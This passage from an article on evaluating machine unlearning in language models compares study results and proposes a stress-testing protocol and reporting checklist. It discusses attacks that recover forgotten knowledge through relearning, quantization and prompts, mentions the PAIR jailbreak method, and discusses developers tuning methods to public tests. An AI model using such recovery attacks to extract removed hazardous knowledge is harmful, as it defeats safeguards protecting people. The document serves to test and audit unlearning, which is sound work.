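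The other tests need the same care. A probe must be linear, scored on people absent from its training data, and compared with a probe trained on random labels. Membership attacks need comparison texts that match the forget set in task, answer length and how often the target appears. Retain-set texts can't be used because the model trained on them. For pictures, the tester can replace a photograph with another of the same subject, write the request inside an image, or learn a faint pixel pattern on some pictures and try it on others.

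The published scores don't fully follow this protocol. Chen and colleagues don't list the relearning steps, learning rate or quantizer they used, although their code is public. When they test metrics, they train on the forget set itself. Under the protocol, membership attacks should do as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained one, but the composite score rewards an AUC close to 0.5. On an attack that uses the size of the model's gradients, the retrained model scores only 0.456 out of 1, so a method that matched it perfectly would lose more than half the marks for that attack.

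### Fixed settings or a search

Fixed settings make results easy to reproduce and compare. If every paper relearns for 13 updates at one learning rate, a difference between two methods can't come from one tester trying harder. But a fixed attack is weak against any method that needs a different rate to undo, as Deeb and Roger found with RepNoise.

A search within a declared budget comes closer to what a determined attacker would do. But it takes more computing time, its result depends on the tester's skill, and the control has to go through the same search. The extra time is a minor objection for small models. Dorna and colleagues report a turnaround of 15 minutes per experiment with their one-billion-parameter model, so testing six learning rates on each of three models would take four and a half hours.

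A standard could require both a fixed setting for comparing methods and a search by anyone who claims removal. It also has to limit how many configurations a developer can try, because a method tuned 27 times has more chances of a good score than one tuned three times. Chen and colleagues tried three configurations for gradient ascent and 27 for NPO. Dorna and colleagues allot 27 trials to every method, although the settings they list for gradient difference come to 20.

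### Average or worst case

Chen and colleagues average the results of their attacks, Diamant and colleagues take the highest score, and Qian and colleagues subtract the highest recovery rate from 1. An average suits a developer who wants to know which method usually withstands attacks, while the worst case suits an auditor, since an attacker needs only one attack to work.

The choice can change which of two methods ranks higher. Qian and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B include two methods tested against three attacks on direct questions. One shifts the model's attention away from key words in the forget set, and the other subtracts the weight change that training on the forget set produces.

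| Method | Repeated sampling | Quantization | Emphasised key words | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 90.8% |
| Weight subtraction | 32.5% | 56.8% | 29.9% | 39.7% | 56.8% |

Attention shifting looks better than weight subtraction on average but much worse in the worst case. Its two recovery rates of zero could also reflect a damaged model. The recovery rate covers only facts that the model had apparently forgotten. Attention shifting had removed 16% of the original accuracy on direct questions and weight subtraction 69%, so the rates for attention shifting are based on far fewer answers.

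An uninformative test can also raise an average. In Open-MMUnlearning, hidden-state probes make up a third of the score for attacks on the model. Every model, including the original, scores between 0.94 and 1.00 on these probes, so they add nearly the same amount to each total. Worst-case results tend to rise with the number of attempts, so a standard that uses them must specify that number.

### One score or a profile

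A single score lets a reader rank methods at a glance, and journals and developers will want one. The trouble is that the ranking depends heavily on how researchers combine the parts. The next table shows three rankings from the same TOFU results. The first two use the harmonic mean, as Dorna and colleagues do, and the last uses the ordinary mean, as in Open-MMUnlearning. (UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after making the correct word less likely, and AltPO trains it to prefer plausible false answers.)

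| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Harmonic, without privacy | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Training to refuse | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
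| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| *Retrained* | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Without privacy, the order nearly turns over: the rank correlation between the first two rankings is about −0.6. Changing only the type of mean lifts gradient difference from last place to second. The retrained model is the best check on a ranking, since unlearning is supposed to reproduce it. It comes first in the first and third rankings, but without privacy, six methods beat it. (The published table repeats 0.58 for the retrained model there, but the formula gives 0.47.)

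The results also depend on how each method's settings were chosen. Dorna and colleagues selected the version of each method with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Selecting this way favours over-forgetting. Some of the 20 or so other versions of gradient difference may have had much better privacy scores, but those scores didn't affect the selection.

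Open-MMUnlearning has a similar problem. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor, which edits selected pathways in the network, tie for first place with a total score of 0.647, above the retrained model's 0.638. On the probability of the correct answer, the original model scores 0.499 and the retrained model 0.254. Gradient difference scores 0.168, a recovered fraction of −0.35, which means it has over-forgotten. MIP-Editor scores 0.489, a fraction of 0.96, so it has barely changed the model on this measure. Chen and colleagues advise reading the total alongside its parts, and these two results are a good reason to publish the parts first. If a standard includes a total, the retrained model should have to rank first on it.

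### Pass threshold or comparison with a retrained model

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer, which a fixed threshold gives even when retraining a model for comparison would cost too much. But the right threshold depends on the questions. Khan and Sohel's limit of 0.05 for forget-set accuracy would fail a retrained model that got more than 5% of the answers right by chance. The thresholds that Dorna and colleagues derived from models whose knowledge was known are better founded, but they hold only for the benchmark and model size used.

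Comparison with a retrained model accounts for guessing, but the rule still needs a margin because scores vary between training runs. A pass must also require more than finding no significant difference. Otherwise, a tester could make a model more likely to pass by asking fewer questions.

A better rule would require the upper end of the interval for the recovered fraction to fall below a stated margin. With a margin of 0.10, the invented Tarn model from the earlier audit would neither pass nor clearly fail the quantization test, because its recovered fraction was 0.05, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.13. If the fraction stayed the same, the auditor would need about 1,000 questions instead of 400 to bring the upper end down to 0.10. The 0.10 is only an example, and the margin should be tighter for dangerous material than for an author's list of novels.

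### Public questions and tuning to the test

Public questions let anyone repeat a test and find mistakes in it, but they also let developers adjust a method until it passes. Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning on the forget set is acceptable in unlearning, since the developer knows exactly what the model should forget. That is reasonable for the facts, but not for the wording of the questions or the choice of attack, which the developer can't know in advance. TOFU originally scored models on the same questions it used in training, so Dorna and colleagues switched to paraphrases.

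Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025) go further in a position paper, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*. Diamant and colleagues cite it, together with BLUR, for the argument that benchmarks often fail to test the area where forgotten and retained knowledge meet. BLUR puts a forget-set question and a retain-set question in the same prompt to test this area, while WMDP++ uses its boundary questions. Dorna and colleagues accept that the criticism applies to the benchmarks in their own library. They say the set-ups may not reflect how models learn or forget, and that the division into a forget set and a retain set needs scrutiny. If the critics are right, standardizing the settings of today's benchmarks would make results comparable but not much more informative.

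In tests by Qian and colleagues, an unlearning method that scored well on direct questions failed in an unfamiliar scenario. PALU, which acts on the first words of an answer and the most probable next words, removed 80.4% of Qwen3-14B's original accuracy on direct questions, the most of six methods. On questions that require backward inference, accuracy rose by 0.9%. The other five methods lowered accuracy on those questions by 31% to 84%, so the format alone doesn't explain PALU's result. A standard limited to direct questions would have ranked PALU first, even if nobody had tuned it to them.

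To detect tuning to the tests, a standard could split its scenarios into a public group for development and a held-out group that an independent tester runs once. The held-out group should contain new wordings and relearning texts of familiar kinds, plus at least one kind of attack new to developers. All three models should be run on both groups, because the held-out questions may be harder. If a method's recovered fraction is 0.05 on the public scenarios and 0.35 on the held-out ones, it has probably adapted to the published tests. A method with 0.20 on both does worse on the public scenarios, but its score is more trustworthy.

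Outsiders can't check a held-out test's questions for errors, they have to trust whoever runs the test, and repeated submissions gradually reveal the contents. Publishing each set when it is retired would help with the first two problems, except where the questions themselves are hazardous. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried something similar to held-out testing with the prompt attack it kept from most of Che and colleagues' team.

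In the meantime, developers can take the simpler precaution of running stress tests only after choosing each method's final version. Chen and colleagues did this, choosing versions by forgetting and utility alone. However, they used the same questions to choose versions and to report results, and they warn that the forgetting and utility scores may be optimistic as a result.

New attacks also need checking before they are added to a common protocol. Diamant and colleagues dropped PAIR, an attack in which one model rewrites prompts to jailbreak another, because its prompts often contained clues or partial answers.

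### Official requirements

The OpenUnlearning and Open-MMUnlearning papers give European and Californian privacy law as reasons for unlearning, but neither cites a stress test specified by the European Data Protection Board, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Such a test may still be required, so a developer with a legal duty to erase data should ask the responsible authority what evidence it accepts. Chen and colleagues warn against treating good scores as a guarantee of complete deletion or legal compliance.

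### A minimal reporting checklist

A report of a stress test should let another tester repeat it and calculate the recovered fraction independently. At a minimum, it should state:

1. The claim under test, and whether users can only ask questions or can also quantize and train the model.
2. The forget-set and retain-set scores of the original, unlearned and retrained models, before and after every intervention. If there is no retrained model, the report should name the substitute.
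3. The unlearning method's exact loss, learning rate and number of steps, how many versions the developer tried, and which score decided between them.
4. Where the relearning text and scoring questions came from, how the tester separated them, and whether any person or fact appears in both.
5. For quantization, the library and version, number of bits, group size, calibration text and computation format, and whether any adapters were merged first.
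6. For relearning, the number of examples and steps, batch size, optimiser, trainable weights and every learning rate tried, with scores along the way.
7. For prompts, the access each attack needs, the number of queries and restarts, the answers sampled per question, and all the versions tried, including those that recovered nothing.
8. The formula for each metric, the decoding settings, and the name of any judge model.
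9. Utility on written answers and on safe questions close to the forgotten subject, as well as on a general benchmark.
10. The number of questions and random seeds, with an interval for each recovered fraction.
11. The result of the same attacks on a model known to hold hidden knowledge.
12. Which scenarios the developer had seen before finishing the model.
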